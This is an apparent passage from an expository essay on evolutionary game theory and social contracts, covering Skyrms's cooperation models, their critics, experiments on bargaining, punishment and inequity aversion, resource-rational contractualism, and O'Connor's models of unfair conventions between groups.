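In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with random meetings, replicator dynamics always eliminates cooperation, because cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners and defectors earn more from each. With the payoffs Skyrms uses, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1, and having a cooperative partner raises it by 2. Cooperators therefore do better only if the correlation *e* is above one half. According to Skyrms, every successful explanation of cooperation in a real Prisoner's Dilemma, from kinship to repeated play, works by bringing cooperative acts together more often than chance would. Gauthier's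 translucent agents do this too, since constrained maximizers recognize one another.

As noted earlier, a 0.6 chance of another round turns this game into a Stag Hunt. Tit for Tat earns the same there as the trigger strategy: 7.5 against itself and 4 against Always Defect, which gets 7 and 5. If a share *x* of the population plays Tit for Tat and the rest always defect, the average payoffs are:

- Tit for Tat: 4 + 3.5*x*
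- Always Defect: 5 + 2*x*

Tit for Tat earns more than Always Defect only when *x*, its share of the population, is above two thirds. In an evenly divided population, Tit for Tat averages 5.75 and Always Defect averages 6, so cooperation disappears. The folk theorem implies that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but a few reciprocators in a population of defectors earn about 4 while the defectors earn about 5.

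Random mistakes favour equal division in the long run, but in this Stag Hunt they work against cooperation. Two thirds of the population would have to switch at once to move it from defection to cooperation, while a third is enough to move it back. If mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time defecting, which here means hunting hare. Living among fixed neighbours does not necessarily help. Skyrms reports that Glenn Ellison studied Stag Hunt players arranged in a circle and found that they also hunt hare most of the time, and reach that state sooner than a large population that mixes at random.

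### Signals, neighbours and partners

Skyrms discusses three ways a few stag hunters could nevertheless prosper. One is a signal that works as a secret handshake, an idea he takes from Arthur Robson. Suppose everyone hunts hare and gets 3. Then a few newcomers arrive who make a certain gesture, hunt stag with anyone who makes it too, and hunt hare with everyone else. Newcomers get 3 when they meet natives, as natives do with each other, and 4 when they meet other newcomers, so the new strategy slowly spreads. Once everyone hunts stag, the gesture can fall out of use, because nobody gains by hunting hare among stag hunters. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector who learned the gesture could exploit everyone who trusted it.

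Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, reports that when players can each send one of two signals before a Stag Hunt, many more starting populations end up hunting stag, even though the signals have no prior meaning. Three signals similarly lead more populations to equal division in the game where players demand a third, a half or two thirds. In small groups, four or five signals can turn a Stag Hunt that favoured hare hunting into one that favours stag hunting. With six, a group can spend most of its time cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but never securely. Some newcomers use a signal to find each other and cooperate, others copy the signal to exploit them, and then new cooperators start again with a different signal.

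Cooperation can also spread outward from a small cluster, provided that people can see beyond those they interact with. If everyone plays with their immediate neighbours but copies the most successful strategy within a wider area, hare hunters near a cluster of stag hunters can see those in the middle, who meet only one another and get 4 every time. If people could see only their own partners, they would mostly notice the stag hunters at the edge, who keep wasting their effort when they meet hare hunters. Skyrms takes the distinction between the neighbourhood people play in and the one they copy from from Eshel, Sansone and Shaked. Kevin Zollman later showed that clusters and handshakes work especially well together, because a signal then only has to be unused locally.

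People can also choose their partners. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle started players with random partners and made them more likely to return to anyone who had brought them a good payoff. Stag hunters learned to hunt with each other. Hare hunters, who get 3 from anyone, ended up together as well. Skyrms and Pemantle then let players occasionally copy the most successful person in the group. If partnerships changed quickly, stag hunters found one another and prospered, and the hare hunters gradually copied them. If partnerships hardly changed, stag hunters who were stuck with hare hunters gave up and hunted hare. When players chose the best reply to their latest partner instead of copying the most successful person, the group split permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never met.

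These mechanisms address a problem Gauthier left open, since his argument gave a lone cooperator among cheats no reason to keep cooperating. A lone stag hunter still gains nothing, but two or three who can find each other gain by hunting together, even before most of the population has changed.

### How spite can spread

If people tend to meet those unlike themselves, the same kind of dynamics can favour harmful behaviour. Skyrms illustrates this with a game he calls Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 2. Defecting against a cooperator is spiteful, because it lowers the defector's own payoff by 1 and the victim's by 2. Defection would die out if people met at random, but it would spread if cooperators and defectors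 always met each other, because defectors would then get twice as much as cooperators.

Small groups produce some negative correlation automatically, because nobody can meet themselves. Suppose one defector joins ten cooperators. A cooperator gets 2.1 from meeting another cooperator and 0.1 from meeting the defector. The defector can only meet cooperators, so it always gets 2. Each cooperator meets the defector one time in ten and averages 1.9. Defection therefore spreads, even though the defector would have received 2.1 by cooperating.

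Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* behave spitefully. They make a poison that kills other strains, although making it slows their own growth. In a well-stirred beaker they cannot invade a large population, but in a petri dish a clump of them can take over. Skyrms finds that spite does best when individuals interact widely but imitate or reproduce only locally, which is the reverse of what helps stag hunters.

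People sometimes do best by finding partners unlike themselves. This happens when two complementary specialists get 2 each by working together, two specialists of the same kind get nothing, and anyone working alone gets 1. Skyrms treats this as a simple model of the division of labour.

### Whether our ancestors played these games

Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, argue that Skyrms has not connected his mathematics to human history. If people ask for half today because of how earlier populations evolved, those populations must often have faced the same game. Yet our ancestors must rarely have had to make simultaneous demands and lose everything if they asked for too much. They also lived in small bands, where people almost always met again. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that asking for half captures a sense of justice, since many people would give more to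 someone who had contributed more to producing the good or would benefit more from it.

Barrett and colleagues also test the model with a strategy that Skyrms did not include. Suppose people toss a coin to decide whether to ask for a third or two thirds. When they meet each other, they average a third. Someone among them who asks for half succeeds only half the time and averages a quarter, so a population of coin-tossers is stable. Strong enough positive correlation would still favour fair players, but Barrett and colleagues could not say whether a fair or a coin-tossing population is more likely to evolve without such correlation.

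In Skyrms's story, a referee eats the cake when the demands are too high. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, asks who this referee is, since an animal strong enough to enforce the rule could take the cake for itself. D'Arms and colleagues suggest a way around this difficulty, which is to let the referee stand for any loss from failing to agree, as when food spoils during an argument or a fight does more harm than the food is worth. On this reading the game is fairly common, but its players usually know each other, so the problem of greedy people choosing modest partners returns.

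Kitcher's doubt about equal strength is harder to answer. When two animals find a fruit tree, one can usually drive the other away. Weaker animals respond by forming alliances, as chimpanzees do. Two animals that would each lose to a third may defeat it together, if the stronger ally leaves the weaker one enough to make helping worthwhile. The loser then looks for an ally of its own. An animal's chances depend on who will help it, and a weak one may do best by accepting small shares, because others choose undemanding allies more often. A payoff table for a single encounter leaves all this out. Skyrms had admitted in his book that he knew of no good account of how coalitions form. Kitcher doubts that a realistic model would have an exact solution, but he thinks Skyrms's models may still be worth extending.

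Kitcher also distinguishes behaving fairly from having a concept of fairness. A greedy newcomer does badly among people who ask for half, but the model doesn't explain why they would resent him more than anyone else whose interests conflict with theirs.

### Which games a robust explanation must cover

In *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2005), Ernst argues that critics and defenders first need to agree on which games model fairness. Neighbourhoods greatly help equal division but make little difference to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Dividing a population into partly isolated groups can help in the division game or the Stag Hunt, but in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a single immigrant defector can destroy a cooperative group. In *Explaining the social contract* (2001), Ernst had argued that results like Skyrms's are highly sensitive to the process being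 modelled, and that the remedy is to simulate the population structures in which our ancestors lived.

In the later paper he proposes three conditions for a fairness game: rational players could end up at an unfair outcome; there is also a fair outcome, which they might or might not reach; and the fair outcome is Pareto-efficient. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the division game all qualify, but a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses does not.

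Ernst's conditions make the task clearer but do not complete it. He mistakenly says that an even split is the only Pareto-efficient outcome of a bargaining game. Any split that uses up the whole good is Pareto-efficient, so his conditions cannot identify the fair one. They also cover both games in which cooperation evolves easily and games in which it hardly evolves at all, so an explanation that works for one game must still be shown to apply to the others.

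### Problems with no cooperative equilibrium

Vlerick (2020), in *The Evolution of Social Contracts*, objects that Skyrms and Binmore concentrate on coordination problems, where people only need to settle on a good equilibrium. In what he calls competition problems, no equilibrium is good for the group. For example, ten shepherds might each keep ten sheep on a pasture that can feed a hundred. A shepherd who adds one more gets 10 per cent more wool, while each of his sheep gets only about 1 per cent less grass. They therefore all add sheep until the pasture is ruined.

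Vlerick agrees that an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is really a Stag Hunt. But in large societies people often deal anonymously with strangers they meet only once, so nobody can punish a cheat by withholding cooperation later. He thinks societies solve such problems by changing the payoffs. If Ann and Ben meet only once, each gains 1 by taking, whatever the other does. If takers were sure to be fined, a fine of more than 1 would make giving the better choice for both. If they had only a one-in-four chance of being fined, the fine would have to be more than 4.

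Someone has to impose the fine, and punishing people takes time and can be dangerous. Vlerick answers that this burden is often small. In small societies, a coalition can punish an offender together, and weapons that kill at a distance reduced the risk to each member. In large societies, rulers gain from the cooperation they enforce, and police officers are paid for their work. He argues that competition between groups then spreads effective rules, because groups that cooperate well win conflicts, attract migrants and are copied by other groups.

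Much of this is compatible with Skyrms and Binmore. Vlerick himself says that social contracts rest on equilibria and that sanctions work by making cooperation advantageous. Once the people who punish are included as players, the larger game may have a cooperative equilibrium that the original game lacked. Binmore treats police officers as players for this reason, and Skyrms defines norms as conventions backed by sanctions. Skyrms also warns that costly punishment is, in evolutionary terms, a form of spite, and that people have stoned heretics believing they were serving their community.

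Vlerick is right, though, that a model with fixed payoffs cannot explain how a society acquired its sanctions. Competition between groups does not fully explain it either. Skyrms describes a model in which mice colonize haystacks, play the Prisoner's Dilemma there for several generations and then scatter. Haystacks founded by cooperators produce more mice, so cooperation can last. But for the founders, the whole cycle is another Stag Hunt, and whether cooperation or defection takes over depends on how many cooperators there were at the start.

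## Whether people behave as the theories assume

Gauthier, Binmore and Skyrms all base their theories on agents who seek higher payoffs or copy those who get them. Real people might follow norms of fairness only because they benefit from doing so, or they might also care about fairness and about others for their own sake. Experimenters try to distinguish these motives by having anonymous strangers play games for money, often only once. A player who gives up money in such a game cannot be protecting a reputation, but may be following a habit formed in everyday life, where reputation matters.

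### Dividing money

Nydegger and Owen ran three bargaining games with ten pairs each. In one, every pair split a dollar evenly. Skyrms remarks that people seldom discuss this result because nobody regards it as an anomaly. The other two games are more informative because different bargaining rules predict different outcomes in them. In the first of these, one player could receive at most 60 cents. In the second, the pair divided chips worth twice as much to one player as to the other.

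| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains | What the pairs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Divide a dollar** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **One player limited to 60 cents** | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **Chips of unequal value** | equal chips | equal chips | equal money | equal money |

The only rule that fits all three games is equal gains in money, which is Binmore's egalitarian rule with equal social indices. Gauthier's 1986 rule fails in two of the games. But the sample was small, and the theories are about utility, which need not rise in proportion to money.

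In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Someone who wanted only money would accept any positive offer. In industrial societies, proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time. Responders do consider how much money they would lose by rejecting. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) raised the stakes in villages in north-east India from 20 rupees to 20,000, and rejections became rare at the highest stakes.

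In the ultimatum game, a generous offer may be prudent because a stingy one risks rejection. In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the offer. Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of more than a hundred papers found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average and that more than a third gave nothing. So fear of rejection explains part of the generosity in the ultimatum game, but many people give something without it.

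Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders accepted nearly every offer, however low, while some people among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, rejected offers of more than half the money. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with people outside their families, but a person's age, sex and wealth explained little. When the Orma of Kenya played a game about contributing to a common fund, they named it after *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for local projects.

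Binmore can take this as evidence that people bring the norms of their own game of life into the laboratory. It is equally strong evidence against the idea that everyone has the same preference for equal shares.

### Contributing and punishing

A public-goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for a group. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), each member of a group of four started with 20 units of money, and every unit a member contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units, but a member who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything ended up with 44. The 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and never met the same person twice.

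Without punishment, contributions started at a moderate level and fell. When players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else, contributions rose from round to round. About 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, although they would never meet that person again and so could not profit if he or she contributed more later.

Binmore, who attributes the early cooperation to everyday habit, thinks people drop the habit as they learn how the game works. James Andreoni (1988) tested that idea by unexpectedly announcing a restart after the last round. Contributions jumped back up, which is odd if the players had only learned that free-riding pays. Urs Fischbacher and colleagues (2001) offered a different explanation after asking 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more,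 and about 30 per cent would give nothing whatever the others did. Contributions in a group with both types would fall even if nobody learned anything, because the first type would give less on seeing the second give nothing. But when Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) had people play with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity, players still matched their contributions to the computers'. At least some apparent reciprocity is therefore habit or confusion, as Binmore suspects.

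Punishment by bystanders is harder to explain by self-interest. Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) gave one player 100 points to share with a second player who had none, while a third player with 50 points watched and could pay to reduce the first player's total. About 60 per cent of the third players punished first players who shared less than half. Henrich and colleagues (2006) ran similar games in fifteen populations and found some willingness to pay to punish in every one, though the amount varied greatly.

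Punishment does not always increase cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran a public-goods game in sixteen cities and found that in some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished others who had contributed *more* than they themselves had, and cooperation hardly improved. The folk theorem would lead one to expect this, since punishment can stabilize bad arrangements as well as good ones.

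Eric Pedersen and colleagues (2013) also doubt that bystanders care as much as the usual experiments suggest. A bystander who is given money and a way to punish may guess what the experimenter wants to see. When they used a design meant to avoid this, victims punished unfair treatment, but witnesses did not, and felt envy more than moral anger. The evidence that people punish those who wrong them is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they punish on behalf of strangers. This matters for Seabright's theory, in which partly unselfish people help to enforce norms.

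### The dispute over inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones who have less. In a game for two, a person's utility is then:

own payoff − *α* × (how far the other is ahead) − *β* × (how far one is ahead oneself)

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, *α*, a person's dislike of being behind, is at least as large as *β*, their dislike of being ahead. In the ultimatum game, a responder with an *α* of 1 rejects anything below a third of the money, and a proposer with a *β* above one half offers an equal split. In Fehr and Gächter's public-goods game, someone with a *β* of 0.6 or more would contribute if everyone else did. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 per cent of people have a *β* of 0.6 and that the rest mind being ahead less, or not at all.

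Suppose Ann and Ben play for dollars and both have an *α* of 0.7 and a *β* of 0.6. If Ben gives, Ann values giving at 2.4 and taking at only 1.6, because taking would put her 4 dollars ahead. If Ann gives, Ben values giving at 1.3 and taking at 1.2. But each still prefers to take if the other takes. Their aversion to inequality has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so each has to trust the other to give. Ben only slightly prefers giving, and if his *α* were 1, he would mind Ann's larger payoff enough to take even if she gave.

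Fehr and Schmidt's model is attractive mainly because it fits both fair and unfair results. Alvin Roth and colleagues (1991) ran two games in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In an ultimatum game, offers stayed well above the minimum. When nine buyers competed for one seller's good, the seller soon got nearly everything. The model predicts this second result because one fair-minded buyer cannot prevent an unequal outcome when the others are bidding, and so may as well bid too.

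Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this theory to illustrate why their field needed higher standards. Shaked had made a similar attack in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006). Their best point is that data from ultimatum games do not determine what percentage of people have each combination of *α* and *β*, so Fehr and Schmidt could choose percentages that also suited other games, and they used a different distribution in later work. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed to estimate the distribution precisely. They had wanted to show that one plausible distribution could fit several very different games, and they regarded the later one as a simplification.

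In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) called the critique "deeply flawed" and defended the wider evidence that people care about others. They argued that the standard model of self-interest fails to predict a considerable range of behaviour in the laboratory, especially where norms govern similar situations in everyday life. In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked pointed out that neither reply had disputed any of their statements of fact.

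Both sides can be right, because evidence that people have motives besides money does not establish this particular formula for inequity aversion. Armin Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between keeping 8 out of 10 and one other division. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 per cent of responders rejected the 8–2 offer. When the alternative was to keep all 10, only 9 per cent rejected it. The 8–2 offer was equally unequal in both cases, so responders were also judging the proposer's intentions. Mariana Blanco and colleagues (2011) had the same people play four games and found that inequity aversion predicted the overall pattern fairly well but individuals' behaviour much less well. This supports Binmore and Shaked's doubts about the model, though it does not show that the players wanted only money.

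Binmore has a subtler explanation of how people play the ultimatum game. Every division of the money is a Nash equilibrium. If responders will refuse anything below 40 per cent, for example, proposers do best to offer 40. With John Gale and Larry Samuelson, he showed in 1995 that people who learn by trial and error can stay near such an equilibrium for a very long time, because responders rarely see low offers and so have little chance to learn to accept them. This explains why offers stay high, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why someone who receives a low offer turns it down.

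### Judging by imagined agreement

The games show what people do with money, but not how they decide what is right. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that people often try to work out what everyone affected would agree to. Real negotiation would be the most accurate method, but it takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts. They imagine the negotiation, reuse an earlier agreement, or follow a general rule that would usually lead to the same result. Someone who wants a granola bar from an absent colleague's desk can imagine what the colleague would say. Someone deciding whether to litter can ask what would happen if everybody did it. New or important cases justify more thought than familiar ones, so people should be readier to depart from a rule in those cases. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism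 Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI systems.

Levine, Chater and colleagues use "contractualism" broadly enough to include Gauthier, and their ideal agreement is usually Nash's bargaining solution. In one of their examples, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second would produce the most money, but the first would never agree. Nash's rule gives them five each, which Levine and colleagues think is closer to ordinary ideas of a fair split. Nydegger and Owen's experiment with chips suggests otherwise, since their subjects would have given the first person about 6.7 tokens and the second about 3.3, so that each got the same amount of money.

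In the main experiments, a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property while the neighbour is away. In the first study in *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), 360 people each judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Different groups saw offers from $100 to $1 million, or a threat to Hank's son. Larger offers made people more willing to allow the damage, and worse damage made them less willing. When asked what Hank owed his neighbour, many people chose half the money, and others chose roughly what the repair would cost. The neighbour might have accepted either of these terms. But 59.7 per cent of participants thought it wrong for Hank to accept in every case they saw.

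A second study tested whether people wanted the money to do the most good. In its scenario, Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he could not reach. He also knew of Carol, whose house somebody else had painted by mistake. Of the 163 participants in the analysis, 42.3 per cent said Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7 per cent said he should refuse. Only 1.8 per cent wanted him to give the money to charity, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol.

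Levine and colleagues conclude that people sometimes imagine a bargain with the owner and sometimes follow the rule against touching other people's property. The results show that most participants were not simply maximizing welfare. They are weaker evidence that people imagine a bargain, because a rule that you should compensate people whose property you damage also favours Steve over Carol. A habit of splitting windfalls equally could explain the other common answer.

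In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman designed a harder test. If people judge by what the parties would agree to, their judgments should favour whoever has the stronger bargaining position. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has more bargaining power because he has less to lose if they cannot agree.

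Across five preregistered experiments with 3,025 people in the United States, participants gave the stronger party more leeway. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave a request that the other party do the unpleasant job 60.2 when it came from the stronger party and 42.3 when it came from the weaker. Flat refusals scored 53.3 for the stronger party and 32.1 for the weaker. But the size of the advantage made almost no difference, although standard bargaining theories imply that a larger advantage should bring better terms. In a study with 754 participants, a refusal by the weaker party scored between 31 and 33 whether he stood to lose slightly more than the other or far more.

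A simpler explanation is that people may think whoever gains most should do the dirty work, which is a rule of equal gains. Frank has less bargaining power because he has more to gain from the rescue, so this rule gives the same answer for Frank and Sam as bargaining power does. To separate the two, an experiment would need a case in which the stronger party also gains more from the agreement.

### The commentaries

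*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. In one of them, *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two scenarios in which Nash's approach gives a definite "rational" outcome. More than 80 per cent called that outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other. This is the most direct evidence against the theory, because it uses the theory's own standard. Levine, Chater and colleagues had already conceded part of the point with the example of a worker who accepts miserable pay because there is no alternative, a deal that benefits both sides but that many people think is wrong.

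Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that the trouble comes from treating contractarianism and contractualism as one view. They say that when the parties are unequal, people rely on principles of fairness and justification that strategic self-interest cannot supply. Levine and colleagues suggest that bargaining could still produce equal rules, because people choose general rules for many situations and someone in the stronger position today may not be in it tomorrow. This argument resembles Binmore's account of food sharing and works only for people who expect to change places.

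Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, question how well anyone can imagine a negotiation. Research on bargaining shows that people overestimate how fair their own position is and how readily others will accept it, even after they have negotiated. People who think the procedure was fair also accept outcomes they would otherwise reject.

Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, object that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, and do not feel free to change them as they would the terms of a deal. This is a strong objection to the idea that all moral thinking is imagined bargaining, but it is weaker against Binmore and Skyrms, because a norm that arose as a solution to a coordination problem may well be more effective if the people who follow it do not think of it as negotiable. Lloyd,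 in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds that resource-rational contractualism has difficulty accounting for judgements about those who cannot bargain. Levine and colleagues revised the theory and clarified its limits in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026).

### What this means for the three authors

Experiments support Gauthier's psychology better than his formula for fair terms. David Sally's 1995 review of experiments on social dilemmas found that letting people talk beforehand raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points, even though nothing enforced their promises. Robert Frank and colleagues (1993) had strangers talk for half an hour before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and the players then predicted one another's choices better than chance. So people are somewhat translucent, and many keep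 agreements that they could profitably break. These results don't establish that people are *constraining* themselves, since they may simply prefer to keep their word, as on MacIntosh's reading.

Binmore's claim that norms depend on a society's way of life has good support, including from a bargaining experiment he and colleagues published in 1993. They trained groups to expect different outcomes by having them play against computers. The groups then settled on different equilibria, and members tended to call their own group's outcome fair. But Binmore underestimates how often people will pay to punish someone who has wronged them, even when they have nothing to gain. He can say that this too is a habit from repeated games, and no experiment on adults can rule that out. However, if the habit survives anonymity, repetition and fairly high stakes, it is for most purposes a motive like any other.

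Skyrms assumes little about motives, so the experiments bear mainly on his mechanisms. Arne Traulsen and colleagues (2010) found that people do imitate successful players, but also try out strategies at random far more often than his models usually allow. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,229 people in fixed neighbourhoods, and cooperation fell to a low level whether the players were arranged on a grid or in a more irregular network. David Rand and colleagues (2011) let some of their 785 participants break and form links as they played, and cooperation persisted when they could do so often. Of the mechanisms Skyrms describes, the freedom to leave a bad partner therefore has better experimental support than fixed neighbourhoods, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

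## Arrangements that are stable but unfair

The freedom to leave a bad partner helps only people who can find a better one. If everyone in one group takes 7 of every 10 units from everyone in another, people in the second group gain nothing by changing partners. Such an arrangement can leave both sides better off than they would be with no agreement, waste nothing and be an equilibrium, yet still be unjust. If morality is mutual advantage, it is hard to say what is wrong with the arrangement.

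### Two groups with visible tags

Cailin O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, uses the division game to set out the problem. Two people each demand 3, 5 or 7 from a total of 10. Everyone has a visible tag, green or yellow, which is the only difference between the groups, and people can make one demand of greens and another of yellows. Suppose yellows always ask greens for 7, and greens always ask yellows for 3. Both do better than the 0 they would get if their demands added up to more than 10. Nobody gains by deviating, since a green who asks for 5 gets nothing while the yellow still asks for 7, and a yellow who asks for 5 gets 5 instead of 7.

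In a single population, unequal demands are wasteful because two people who both ask for 7 sometimes meet. Tags remove the waste, since each person can tell from the other's colour which demand to make. Tags also lift what Skyrms called the Darwinian veil of ignorance. A strategy's success now depends on who uses it, because people's tags affect what others demand of them. People of the same colour may still divide equally with each other.

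In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2000), Axtell, Epstein and Young showed how such a convention could arise by accident. They simulated 50 dark and 50 light agents who met at random and differed only in these tags. Each agent remembered the demands of 20 earlier opponents of each type and usually made whatever demand would have done best against them. One time in five it chose at random. In one run, division was close to equal both within and between the groups after 150 periods. In another, dark agents were getting 70 per cent from light agents after 225 periods, though each group divided equally among its own members. In a third run, the dark agents again dominated, and the light agents also kept failing to agree with one another.

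Axtell and colleagues report that equal division prevails in the very long run if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length and random choices are rare. But reaching it may take an extremely long time. A light agent does better by asking for half only if more than three fifths of the dark opponents it remembers asked for less than 70 per cent. With a memory of 20, at least 13 opponents must have departed from the norm, and the chance of that is about one in eight million. The norm gives way only if many light agents have such experiences at about the same time. Even with ten agents of each type and a memory of ten, escapes from class systems were so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long they took.

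### How often unfair conventions arise

Axtell and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with single runs and do not count how often each occurs. According to O'Connor, two groups in their model reach equal division most often but also regularly reach the unequal conventions.

Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, give frequencies for a richer game in which people produce a good before dividing it. Each partner first chooses how hard to work. If their combined work is enough, they divide a product worth 10, with each demanding 4, 5 or 6. Cochran and O'Connor ran the replicator dynamics for two groups from 100 million random starting points.

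| Convention between the groups | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| **Equal work, equal reward** | 20.0% |
| **One group works more and gets more** | 11.4% |
| **One group works more for an equal reward** | 33.4% |
| **Equal work, but one group gets more** | 16.6% |
| **One group works more and gets less** | 18.6% |

They count the first two conventions as equitable, so about 69 per cent of runs ended inequitably. The game has nine stable conventions if we count those that favour different groups separately, and six of them are inequitable, so picking one at random would give an inequitable result two times in three. The high figure therefore mostly reflects the number of inequitable conventions, and it would change if the game offered different options.

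In an undivided population, everyone worked equally and shared equally in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent when there were two groups. When people could adjust their demands to how hard their partners had worked, the proportion of inequitable runs fell only to 56 per cent. When Cochran and O'Connor replaced the replicator dynamics with small groups of agents who learned from memory, about half the runs were inequitable.

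### How group size and power matter

In a population of 18 yellows and 2 greens, each green meets yellows nine times as often as each yellow meets greens. Greens therefore learn to deal with yellows faster than yellows learn to deal with them. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, examines when this puts the minority at a disadvantage, an effect that Justin Bruner first described.

As in the single population described earlier, asking for 5 earns the most on average against someone equally likely to make each demand, and asking for 3 earns more than asking for 7. Equal division therefore remains common. But when a group moves away from equal division, its fast learners are more likely to start asking for 3 than for 7, and the larger group then learns to take advantage of them. If the unequal demands are 2 and 8, asking for 8 earns 2.67 and asking for 2 earns only 2, so fast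 learning tends to favour the minority, though less strongly.

With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90 per cent, the majority came to demand 7 in about 20 per cent of O'Connor's runs. When she made people more likely to demand 7 the first time they met someone from the other group, the figure rose to about 85 per cent. Aversion to risk and existing discriminatory norms also made things worse for minorities. With demands of 2 and 8, each of these changes could turn the minority's advantage into a disadvantage. Being in a minority therefore does most harm when combined with prejudice or poverty, since poorer people have more reason to avoid risks. O'Connor also reports that Aydin Mohseni and colleagues (2021) found a similar disadvantage for smaller groups in an experiment with people.

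Unequal power has a more direct effect. Bruner and O'Connor modelled academic collaborations in which one partner has less to lose if the project fails, and found that the other partner can end up with worse terms. Suppose yellows get 2 when bargaining fails and greens still get 0. A green does better to ask for 3 than for 5 once more than two fifths of yellows ask for 7, but the same is true for a yellow only once more than two thirds of greens ask for 7. Greens are therefore more likely to give in first.

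LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, found that even one powerful member makes a whole group more likely to gain the advantage. People who learn to give way to that member also give way to others in the group. This could help explain why women who earn as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework. O'Connor has also modelled what happens when a group that does well now has a better fallback later. In that model, one group always ends up with a lasting advantage.

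### Shares according to threats

Rawls complained that shares set by threat advantage are not just, which is one reason he put his choosers behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose that in the division game yellows can secure 4 without an agreement and greens can secure nothing. An agreement worth 10 then adds 6. Nash's rule, Gauthier's 1986 rule and Binmore's egalitarian rule with equal social indices all split this gain equally, so yellows get 7 and greens get 3. The three rules disagree about Ann and Ben, but here they all recommend the convention that O'Connor calls unfair. They do so whether yellows earn their 4 by their own work or extract it from greens by force.

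Evolutionary accounts also face this complaint. LaCroix and O'Connor cite Peyton Young's proof that Nash's solution is the outcome most robust to rare mistakes when two populations play the division game. In the very long run, therefore, a better fallback brings a larger share even if nobody consciously threatens anyone.

### Contracts of domination

Carole Pateman, in *The Sexual Contract* (1988), and Charles Mills, in *The Racial Contract* (1997), argue that actual social contracts have been contracts of domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pateman describes an implicit agreement among men to enforce patriarchy, and Mills describes a sometimes explicit agreement among white people to enforce white supremacy. The parties to these contracts value the lives of outsiders less than their own, deny them effective political power and regard them as intellectually inferior.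 Pateman and Mills use the idea of a contract to explain and condemn this oppression.

These contracts differ from the one between greens and yellows. Greens get bad terms, but they are parties to the arrangement and prefer getting 3 to getting 0. Mills's racial contract is only among white people. Those it excludes need not gain anything, and people whom colonizers enslaved or killed were far worse off than if the colonizers had never come. O'Connor accepts that her basic models, in which people bargain freely, do not represent this history. The models support a narrower claim, that divisions that should not affect anyone's share often do.

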